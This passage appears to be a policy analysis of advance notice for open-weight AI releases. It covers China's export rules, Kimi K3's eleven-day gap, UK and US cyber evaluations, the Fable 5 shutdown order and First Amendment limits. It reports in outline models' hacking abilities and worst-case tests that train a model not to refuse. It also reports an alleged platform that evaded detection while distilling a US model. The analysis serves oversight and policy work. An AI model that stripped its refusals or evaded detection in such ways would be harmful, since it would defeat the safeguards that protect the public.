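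Future notices could come even later. The ministry promises that open-source exports will be "即报即出", roughly meaning they can leave as soon as the developer reports them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks it is unclear how this will work in practice. Taken literally, the phrase means Beijing would learn of a release before the public but might have no time to examine the model.

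Beijing could learn of a release sooner if the developer wanted foreign companies to host the model from the first day, because sending them the weights in advance would itself be an export. The ministry offers automatic licensing for deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad, where it considers the risk easier to control. A developer that gave weights to an American cloud company might instead have to go through a full review before the public release.

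The ministries could also use the list to stop some releases. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. These entries seem aimed at specialized tools, but if a general model were exceptionally good at hacking, officials could argue that its weights contained the same technology.

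Developers judge for themselves whether the duty applies to them, so a company could decide that its model falls just short of the criteria. ChinaTalk also expects some developers to rush out large models before the final list takes effect. Moving a company's headquarters to another country would no longer help it much in avoiding the duty, because a change to foreign control is a reason to register. A company that trained its model and kept the weights entirely outside China would have a better argument that the duty doesn't apply, since nothing would cross the border. The American remote-access rule makes that harder by pushing training back into China, where it is visible to the Chinese government but not to the US government.

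There seems to be no public record of a final list since the consultation closed. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the proposal as a draft on 17 November, but their article relies on documents published by 17 October, so it gives little evidence of what happened later. The duty to register continues until the ministries publish a final list and it takes effect.

### Would Beijing tell Washington?

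A developer's registration goes to the Chinese commerce ministry, and the draft doesn't provide for sharing it with other governments. The Chinese government could therefore patch systems in its own hospitals and power grids before a dangerous model came out, while the US government would learn of the release along with everyone else. The Chinese government might also use the time to look for ways to exploit the model.

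The United States and China could discuss advance warning in the regular AI dialogue that the United States announced after President Trump met President Xi in September 2026. The United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report from October, says the channel lets each country notify the other of incidents that could threaten national security. A planned release is not an incident, so the channel as described would not provide advance notice, though a government might use it after someone had used the model in an attack.

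The US and Chinese governments would have to agree on which models to include before Chinese registrations could serve as warning for Washington. Both already use a threshold of 10^26 operations in some of their rules, but a treaty with that threshold would have covered no Chinese model released by October 2026. A threshold of two trillion parameters would be a more useful starting point, and either government could check a model's parameter count once its weights were public.

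They would also need to agree on timing and content. Beijing would have to make developers wait between registering and publishing, because it cannot pass on a notice 22 days before a release if the developer may publish on the day it registers. The notice would have to include the planned release date, the intention to publish the weights, and any results from tests of dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk's account of the registration form lists the recipient, the user, the end use and the level of secrecy, but no such tests.

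China would probably want limits on how American officials used the information. A notice that a Chinese company was about to release a powerful model could help the United States decide which company to sanction, or let American competitors release their own models sooner. China might insist that the notice go only to a small group of evaluators.

Rivals have made this kind of arrangement before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Each side could detect the other's launches, so it would know if a notice was missing. A missing notice would also be obvious for an open-weight release, because everyone can see the model on the day it appears. But evaluating a model takes far longer than the 24 hours that were enough for missile launches.

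China's commerce ministry has said it wants to work with other countries, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. Washington would find it hard to offer equal treatment at present, because it receives no compulsory notice of American open-weight releases that it could share in return, and its voluntary review reportedly exempts them.

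## How much warning do open-weight developers already give?

Moonshot AI gave eleven days' public warning before it published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. British and American evaluators used the time to test the hosted model and published their findings four days before the weights came out. But Moonshot had released several earlier models with no such gap, so officials could not have counted on one.

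### From launch to open weights

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July through its website, apps and API. In *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, the company promised to release the full weights "by July 27, 2026". That date was a deadline, so Moonshot could have released them sooner.

Some reports, including Scientific American's, date the launch to 17 July. The evaluators use Thursday 16 July, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported the launch that day, when the model had been available for only hours. The difference is probably due to time zones, since Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in summer.

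The launch started an argument on social media over the weekend among President Trump's current and former AI advisers (Nusca, 2026, *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?*). David Sacks blamed the safeguards on American models for making the country less competitive, while Sriram Krishnan backed a call to leave the matter to the free market. By Monday 20 July the administration was reportedly considering restrictions, including the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that American firms need a license to supply (Notebookcheck, *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek*).

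On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He alleged in a post, quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, that Moonshot had built an internal platform for this that could switch between ways of reaching American models "to avoid detection". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. A Reuters report in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, dates both posts to 22 July. Caixin Global dates Bessent's post a day later, but in an AI-generated summary, so the Reuters date is safer.

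Kratsios did not publish his evidence. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had been public only since 1 July, which left about two weeks to distill it and train K3. Fable 5 was also public for three days in June before Anthropic suspended it, though that would not add much time. It is implausible that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's answers in that time, but it could have used them in a short final stage of training. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, China's commerce ministry also calls the accusation baseless and claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

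The joint British and American assessment came out on 23 July. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter that argued for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions on open models. Caixin Global reports that 25 organizations, including Meta and Microsoft, backed it at first, and that 132 had backed it by 28 July, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that open weights inherently make security easier.

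Moonshot published the weights late on Monday 27 July, as promised. The model's Hugging Face page had a public countdown, so anyone could have known about the release in advance. When Notebookcheck updated its account that week, the US government had issued no order, regulation or ban.

### What could evaluators learn from the hosted model?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates models for the British government, and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) seven days after Kimi K3's hosted release. The assessment covers only hacking and reports results from two tests.

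The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target.

The second, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

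| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited to run arbitrary code, out of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was therefore well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest.

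The most worrying result is that K3 completed one simulated attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and had a path for the attack deliberately built in. But only a few months earlier, GPT-5.5 had been the second model to finish one of these simulated attacks, according to AISI.

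K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. This made the hosted model a better guide to the open-weight version, because there were few refusals to remove, at least for hacking. Fine-tuning might still have improved its skills.

The evaluators ran only a "selective set" of tests, citing the specifics of K3's hosting setup without elaborating. They may have held back their most sensitive material because whoever ran the servers could see what they sent. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

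When UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July, K3's weights were not yet out. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once it could download the weights. It had tested those models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on several simulated networks.

Outside evaluators also had to wait for the weights to run a worst-case test, which uses a copy of the model fine-tuned for misuse. OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss by training it not to refuse and then training it further in biology. Nobody outside Moonshot could run such a test on K3 before 27 July unless the company shared the weights privately. The joint assessment does not test whether K3 helps with biological or chemical weapons, though evaluators could have run some tests of this through the hosted model.

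UK AISI and CAISI updated the text of their Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August, 16 days after the weights became public, and still called it preliminary. The main findings match those The Decoder reported from the July version in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. As of 26 October, no title in UK AISI's list of posts announced a fuller evaluation of K3. UK AISI may have run one privately or included the results in a post about something else.

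### Could the United States have stopped the release?

After the assessment, four days remained before publication. The agency in the earlier example needed three days to decide and five to act once it had finished its evaluation. On that schedule, officials who began deciding on 23 July would have finished acting on 31 July, four days after publication.

They would also have needed a way to respond, and their leverage over a Chinese laboratory was indirect. Moonshot was reportedly considering a Hong Kong stock listing and a funding round that could value it at more than $30 billion, and sanctions might have deterred investors. A clear threat of sanctions if Moonshot released the weights might have delayed the release or led the company to publish them immediately.

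There is no public evidence that officials made such a threat. The posts by Kratsios and Bessent concerned alleged theft, and the published quotations contain no request to hold back the weights. Kratsios also defended open models and legitimate distillation. Officials had little reason to treat the release as an emergency, because K3 was much worse at hacking than models already on sale. A week after publication, they reportedly exempted open-weight models from the new federal review.

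The government could not have ordered Moonshot to wait, but it also seems not to have tried very hard to persuade it. Its treatment of Anthropic in June suggests that it could act quickly when it wanted to and the company was American. The K3 release does not show that warning is useless against a foreign developer. Showing that would require a case in which tests found a serious danger, officials pressed for a delay, and the developer published anyway.

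Warning can also help people who have no power over the developer. A company that learned on 23 July that K3 could sometimes break into a weakly defended network had four days to start securing its own. That is very little time for a large organization, but enough to install an overdue update.

### How typical was the eleven-day gap?

Moonshot had left no such gap with four earlier models. South China Morning Post's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2* reports that the company announced K2 and opened its weights together in July 2025. Developments Today's *Kimi K2.6 enters the frontier race with an open-weight pitch* reports that K2.6 was available through Moonshot's own services and as a download at the same time. AI Tech Connect's *Kimi K2.7-Code* describes a similar launch for a coding model. The last two sources are weak, but they agree with the general pattern.

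| Model | Announcement or hosted release | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Same day | 0 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | 0 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Same day | 0 days |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 12 June 2026 | Same day | 0 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |

Among five Moonshot models with a known gap, the median gap is zero days and the range is 0 to 11 days. The models were chosen to compare K3 with Moonshot's earlier practice. The sample excludes K2.5 and cannot represent open-weight developers in general.

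Other companies have given longer notice. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight model, postponed the release for more safety tests, and published gpt-oss that August. Officials had more than four months' notice, but the public could not try the model until the weights came out. The French company Mistral reportedly previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights 21 days later, on 27 October. A preview is more useful to evaluators than an announcement alone, because they can start testing.

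The gap greatly affected when the public learned of official tests. CAISI (2025) published its evaluation of K2 Thinking on 12 December, 36 days after the weights came out, while the joint assessment of K3 appeared four days before that model's weights did. The two evaluations differed in scope, and CAISI may have finished testing K2 Thinking well before it published. Still, no evaluator without private access could have tested K2 Thinking before its weights were public.

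Moonshot said it was using the gap to work with hosting companies and open-source software maintainers so that the release would go smoothly, a reason unrelated to warning governments. K3 is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, and its unusual design needed new code in vLLM, a popular program for running models. Hosts also had contracts to settle, because K3's license requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million. A developer releasing a smaller model of a familiar design might have no reason to wait.

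Moonshot may also have gained commercially from being the only seller for eleven days. Any gain was limited because demand soon exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers.

Officials also get a vaguer warning, regardless of what open-weight developers announce, because closed models usually reach similar capabilities first. NTIA called this lead time the policymaking runway. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

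### Would a legal duty add anything?

The American state laws would have added no warning of K3's release, since the model very probably fell below their compute threshold. Moonshot voluntarily disclosed that it would publish the weights and by when, which those laws do not require.

A stronger duty could improve on Moonshot's announcement. It would apply to same-day releases such as K2 Thinking, where officials had no public warning. It could fix the earliest release date, so that a developer who promised the weights "by" the 27th could not publish them on the 18th. It could also require the results of safety tests. Moonshot's announcement included scores for coding, office work and understanding images, and a warning that K3 could be too proactive, but no results from tests of biological or cyber misuse.

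Private access to the weights before release would help most. UK AISI and CAISI might then have run the tests they put off, and they could have fine-tuned K3 before anyone else did. A foreign developer might refuse, or might not trust a rival government with its most valuable files. But it would already be planning to publish those files a few days later, so sharing them would carry less commercial risk than sharing the weights of a closed model.

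### Might developers stop announcing their plans?

A badly designed duty could reduce the warning developers now give voluntarily. If the law required a long filing as soon as a company announced an open-weight release, the company could avoid the work by saying nothing until the weights were ready. If a hosted preview triggered the duty, the company might skip the preview too. Officials would then lose the chance to test a model like K3 early.

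The reaction to K3 may already have given developers a reason to keep quiet about planned releases. Within six days of the launch, before it had published the weights, Moonshot faced an accusation of theft and talk of sanctions. Another Chinese company could conclude that it is safer to publish the weights first and respond to objections afterward. No developer is known to have done this because of K3, but ChinaTalk used similar reasoning when it predicted that some would rush out large models before China's export rules took effect.

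Developers also have good reasons to announce early. Customers need time to plan, hosting companies have to prepare their servers, and attention helps a company looking for investors. A legal duty to notify would not remove these reasons, but it might let a company replace a public announcement with a confidential notice to one government. If Moonshot had told only an office in California about its plans, evaluators in London and a hospital in Ohio might not have known about the release in advance.

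Lawmakers could avoid much of this by counting the notice period back from the publication of the weights, so that a developer could not postpone or avoid the duty by staying silent. They could also accept as notice a public announcement that gave the release date and said the weights would be public. With a 22-day standstill, Moonshot could then have announced K3 on 5 July and still published on 27 July. If it had waited until 16 July to announce, it would have had to hold the weights until 7 August, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to announce sooner.

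## Are the notice windows long enough to act on?

Most of the notice windows are too short. Judging by how long similar work has taken, a government would need between 10 and 77 days to obtain an open-weight model, test it, decide what to do and act. The state laws guarantee no advance notice, and the European Union's rule can provide months of notice or none. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 would be enough for a quick response but not a slow one. But officials have reportedly exempted open-weight models from that order's review.

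### What each rule allows

| Rule | Notice before release | Standstill? |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency reports (California, New York, Illinois) | 0 days | No |
| EU AI Act | No fixed period; notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold, or of the developer learning that it will | No |
| Executive Order 14409, as signed | Up to 30 days, voluntary | No |
| Executive Order 14409, May draft | Up to 90 days | Apparently not |
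| American AI Security Act (a bill) | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Yes |

The EU's two weeks limit how long a developer may take to file. They don't give the European Commission two weeks before the release.

Industry lobbied over the length of the federal window. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The analysis lists only one other notable change to that part of the order, which suggests that the 90-day review was also voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the review mandatory.

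The 30-day window is also poorly defined. De Mooy points out that nobody has specified when it starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. A participating developer would presumably hold its model back while officials examined it, but could stop waiting at any time.

### How long do access and testing take?

Evaluators can get access almost immediately if the model is already available as a hosted service. The British and American evaluators published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its hosted launch, so they can't have waited long to begin.

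Testing the weights themselves before publication takes more preparation. The developer would have to trust the agency with the files, and the agency would need enough chips and working software to run them. Moonshot gave hosting companies eleven days to prepare for K3. An agency starting from nothing might need about as long, or longer if it first had to negotiate a confidentiality agreement.

Evaluation times vary more. The K3 assessment took at most a week, but it covered only hacking, and the evaluators called it preliminary. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the weights came out, though some of that time probably went into writing and review. According to National Law Review, GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was released in mid-June and CAISI judged it in July, at least two weeks later.

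Independent testers of closed models have often had little time before release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, also tested o3 before release. It cautioned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

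### Why open weights need longer tests

Evaluators of an open-weight model have to find out what it could do after other people have altered it, whereas evaluators of a hosted model can concentrate on the version customers will use. Nobody can correct the evaluators' mistakes once an open-weight model is released.

Evaluators would have to retrain the model for misuse before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They might also connect it to software tools and repeat the tests. A low score might mean only that they had trained the model badly, and another team with better data could get a different result, so a careful evaluator would try several methods.

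OpenAI's release of gpt-oss gives some idea of how long extra safety testing takes. On 11 July 2025, days before the planned launch, Sam Altman announced that the company was postponing it to run more safety tests. OpenAI published the weights 25 days later, on 5 August. It may have used some of those days for other work, but it had also built the model and already had the chips and staff, advantages that a government agency would lack.

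Evaluators could save some time by skipping most safeguard tests, since there is much less point in testing safeguards that any user can remove. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch attempts to break through that model's safeguards.

### The letter that switched off Fable 5

The US government can act quickly once it has decided to. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department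 had sent the letter.

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The date officials first heard of this isn't public. If it was after the launch, they took at most three days to decide and act.

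Commerce could move this fast because it used a private letter under existing export-control powers. National Law Review notes that the order never appeared in the Federal Register. The department had sent Nvidia a similar private letter in April 2025, requiring a license to sell its H20 chips to China. But according to an essay in Lawfare, the government had used export controls on training chips before the Anthropic order, never on a model itself.

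The letter worked because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. If they had been public for three days, people who had downloaded the model could have kept using it. Commerce would also have had a weaker legal case, because US export regulations generally don't cover software and information that anyone can get freely.

Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Running a large model might require a cloud company, which Commerce could write to. Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, so their users don't need a cloud company.

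The letter's limits were visible almost at once. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. Moonshot had published the weights of K2.7's coding version on the day of the letter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and, according to the Lawfare essay, marketed it as one any business could download and run on its own hardware. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the technique revealed nothing special about Fable 5, but if its tests were right, the government had switched off one model with this ability while people could freely download another.

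A similar letter might have stopped an American developer from publishing weights if it had arrived before they were published. Foreign nationals can access a public download, so an order to keep the model from them would prohibit publishing the weights. Even three days' notice could then be enough if officials already knew what was wrong with the model.

Officials may well not know before a release that it will concern them. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and UK AISI for weeks before launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced its release plans. They apparently became concerned only later. Anthropic then worked with the government to review the Amazon report and train a new filter, which CAISI tested. Commerce approved limited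 access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, and Fable 5 returned after 19. With an open-weight model, all of that work would have had to happen before release.

### Putting numbers on the response

The government can take much longer to decide than it did with Fable 5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release of GPT-5.6 when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned the company not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. The limited release lasted about two weeks before the government approved a broad one.

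Acting also takes longer if the government needs a court order. No court has yet ruled on a request to stop an open-weight release, but a dispute over government contracts gives a rough comparison. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a district court blocked parts of the government's action 27 days later, on 26 March. That period included the time Anthropic's lawyers needed to prepare their case, and the government's lawyers would also need time to prepare before asking a court to stop a release.

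| Step | Quick | Slow | Basis for the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | 1 day | 11 days | Kimi K3's hosted launch; preparation by K3's hosts |
| Evaluate | 6 days | 25 days | Kimi K3 assessment; OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss |
| Decide | 2 days | 14 days | Fable 5; GPT-5.6 |
| Act | 1 day | 27 days | Commerce's letter; the court ruling of March 2026 |
| Total | 10 days | 77 days | |

These totals are rough. The quick total allows time only for tests of hacking, without any retraining of the model. The slow total assumes that every step goes badly and that none overlap, although lawyers could start drafting an order while the tests were running. The agency in the earlier example needed 22 days, which is closer to the quick total.

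Subtracting each total from the notice window gives the usable margin:

| Window | Days of notice | Margin, quick response | Margin, slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency report | 0 | −10 | −77 |
| EU, training run planned well ahead | 170 | +160 | +93 |
| EU, threshold crossed at the last minute | −7 | −17 | −84 |
| Industry's preferred federal window | 14 | +4 | −63 |
| Executive Order 14409, full period | 30 | +20 | −47 |
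| American AI Security Act, with extension | 60 | +50 | −17 |
| Executive Order 14409, May draft | 90 | +80 | +13 |

The two EU rows use the earlier examples, where one developer files 170 days before publication and the other files a week after publication. In the first case, officials have less than 170 days for testing because the notice arrives before there is a model to test. If training ended on 15 June and the developer published on 1 September, officials would have 78 days with a finished model. A slow response would then end one day before publication, if the developer cooperated from the start.

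Of the American notice windows, only the one in the 90-day draft could be long enough for a slow response, and even that draft did not guarantee enough time, because 90 days was a maximum. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review under the signed order could be too short to identify the risks.

A long window also hurts developers, because open-weight models have been improving quickly and a model that waits 77 days may come out after a better competitor. Most models would presumably not need that long, which favors a short wait that officials can extend when early tests find something serious.

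### How other notice rules handle waiting

Merger law already combines advance notice with a waiting period that officials can extend. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. The wait is 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. In a minority of mergers, officials need more information and send a "second request" for documents, and the companies must then generally wait until 30 days after supplying them.

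If the waiting period ends without a challenge, the companies may merge. To stop them, the government normally has to persuade a judge. The American AI Security Act would similarly let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline. But missing a deadline matters less with mergers, because the government can still sue to break up the combined company later, though that would be slow and costly.

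Chemical regulation is stricter. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, and the agency can extend its review by up to 90 more days. Until 2016, the company could generally begin once the time ran out. Congress then changed the law so that production can't start until the EPA decides whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If the agency is late, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

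The chemical rule is now closer to prior approval than to a standstill. An open-weight developer could reasonably worry that Congress would also remove the deadline from a 30-day standstill after the first bad release. But chemicals resemble weights more than mergers do, because a chemical that has spread through rivers and soil, like released weights, can be almost impossible to recover.

The rules for publishing encryption software require much less. From 2000, people could put encryption source code on the internet if they emailed the government its location, or a copy, by the time they published it. They did not have to wait for an answer. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for most published code but kept it for code that uses nonstandard cryptography.

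Encryption code is technically close to open model weights, since both are files that anyone can copy and nobody can recall. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports that the US government treated strong encryption as a munition in the early 1990s and required a license to publish it. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in 1996, after a judge ruled that source code was speech.

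Strong encryption was also available around the world by then, so delaying one more program would have protected very little. Delaying an open-weight model would likewise protect very little if it is no more dangerous than those people can already download. The comparison doesn't apply to a model that gives the public a harmful ability for the first time, and officials can't tell which kind a model is until someone has tested it.

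### Is a standstill a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it takes place, and American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. A mandatory wait before publishing weights would raise this objection only if weights count as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect distributing weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and they are mainly used to tell a machine what to do. He compares them to object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs. In an encryption case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, an appeals court held that source code was protected but expressly declined to decide about object code.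 That opinion has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then settled.

One could reply that weights are scientific data, which the First Amendment might protect even if nobody can read them easily. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. He accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, but thinks most users can rely on hosted services. His point about hosted services is less convincing for researchers who study a model's internals, since they need the weights themselves.

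An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to be "pure speech", though it concedes that this is contestable. If courts agreed, the government would face strict scrutiny and have to show that a restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says weights are probably not protected speech but considers what would happen if they were. It distinguishes an order against a particular publication from a licensing system with fixed procedures. To justify such an order, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979, a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the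 case after a newspaper printed similar information.

A licensing system has a better chance in court. According to Mark and Scher, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching certain skills to terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. That precedent would help a government worried about a model's possible future misuse. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), an earlier presentation of the project, includes a note calling the analysis a starting point.

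By these standards, a 30-day standstill that ends automatically would be easier to defend than an open-ended review. A court might not consider 77 days prompt. De Mooy proposes published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal for the sake of accountability, but they would also help a review meet these standards.

The trigger also matters, because courts are more lenient toward rules that apply regardless of what someone is saying. A standstill for every model above a compute threshold fits that description fairly well. One that applied only to models able to give instructions for making a pathogen would look more like a restriction on particular information. The compute threshold is therefore probably safer in court, but it misses the leading open-weight models.

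The law could still face a First Amendment challenge even though a foreign developer lacks constitutional rights. Mark and Scher note that the amendment also protects listeners, and that the Supreme Court has upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. An American company or researcher who wanted a Chinese model could therefore sue over the delay.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. This seems the most practical advice, since those protections would burden the government much less than losing the whole law in court.

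Removing the standstill would reduce the legal risk but not eliminate it. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. A confidential notice of a release date should be easier to defend than a public report on a model's dangers, because the developer would not have to publish anything or take a position on a disputed subject.

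### What officials can do without power to block

A short window can still be useful if officials use it to protect likely targets. Suppose they get 30 days' notice and take seven to get access to the model and evaluate it quickly. They find that it can exploit a flaw for which a patch already exists. Hospitals, banks and others then have 23 days to install the patch. A 2021 directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix newly exploited flaws. An organization working at that speed would finish nine days before the weights were released.

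A flaw without a patch takes longer to deal with. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a problem before publishing the details. A company that needed all 90 days would finish 67 days after the weights became public. It might work faster in an emergency, but rushed patches can break other things, and customers still have to install them.

There may also be far too many flaws to fix in one notice window. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers in April 2026. If an open-weight model had similar abilities, the federal clearinghouse would have to decide which flaws threatened the most people and get those fixed first.

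Some of this work can begin before any notice arrives. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If that is right, software makers have at least about 120 days after a closed model shows a new ability, which is enough for a 90-day repair. They would then learn from the notice how much time they had left, and whether the new model could exploit something they had overlooked.

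An open-weight developer could help by giving software makers access to the model before publishing it, as Anthropic did with its closed Mythos models. A leak would give attackers a head start of only days or weeks, since the developer was going to publish the weights anyway.

Operators of critical infrastructure need more specific warnings than notice that a powerful model is coming. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often have few security staff. A useful warning would name the affected product, explain what to install or disconnect, and give a date. The Congressional Research Service says the clearinghouse could strengthen these operators' defenses if its information is timely and specific enough to act on. The Service also warns that a collection of sensitive details about models and threats would attract hackers.

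Notice is less useful against biological misuse. Companies that make DNA to order could check customers and sequences more carefully after a warning, and health agencies could review their emergency plans. But developing a vaccine or treatment would take far longer than any window in the table.

Officials can also ask the developer to wait. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, even though Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI could do this because it could sell hosted access to a few customers first. An open-weight developer can't publish weights to only a few people, but it could delay the release, offer a hosted version temporarily, publish a less capable model, or retrain the model to remove some dangerous knowledge.

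Informal pressure also carries risks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register, in comments quoted by Tom's Hardware, that the government's role in choosing early recipients could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A private request may also leave the developer without written reasons or a decision it can appeal. A legal standstill with a fixed end could treat developers more fairly than a voluntary system in which refusing is risky.

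The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes offering American laboratories protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Officials could then plan their tests months ahead. But the arrangement would cover only laboratories that wanted the antitrust protection, and a laboratory that had promised a model by a certain date would have a reason to hurry the evaluation.
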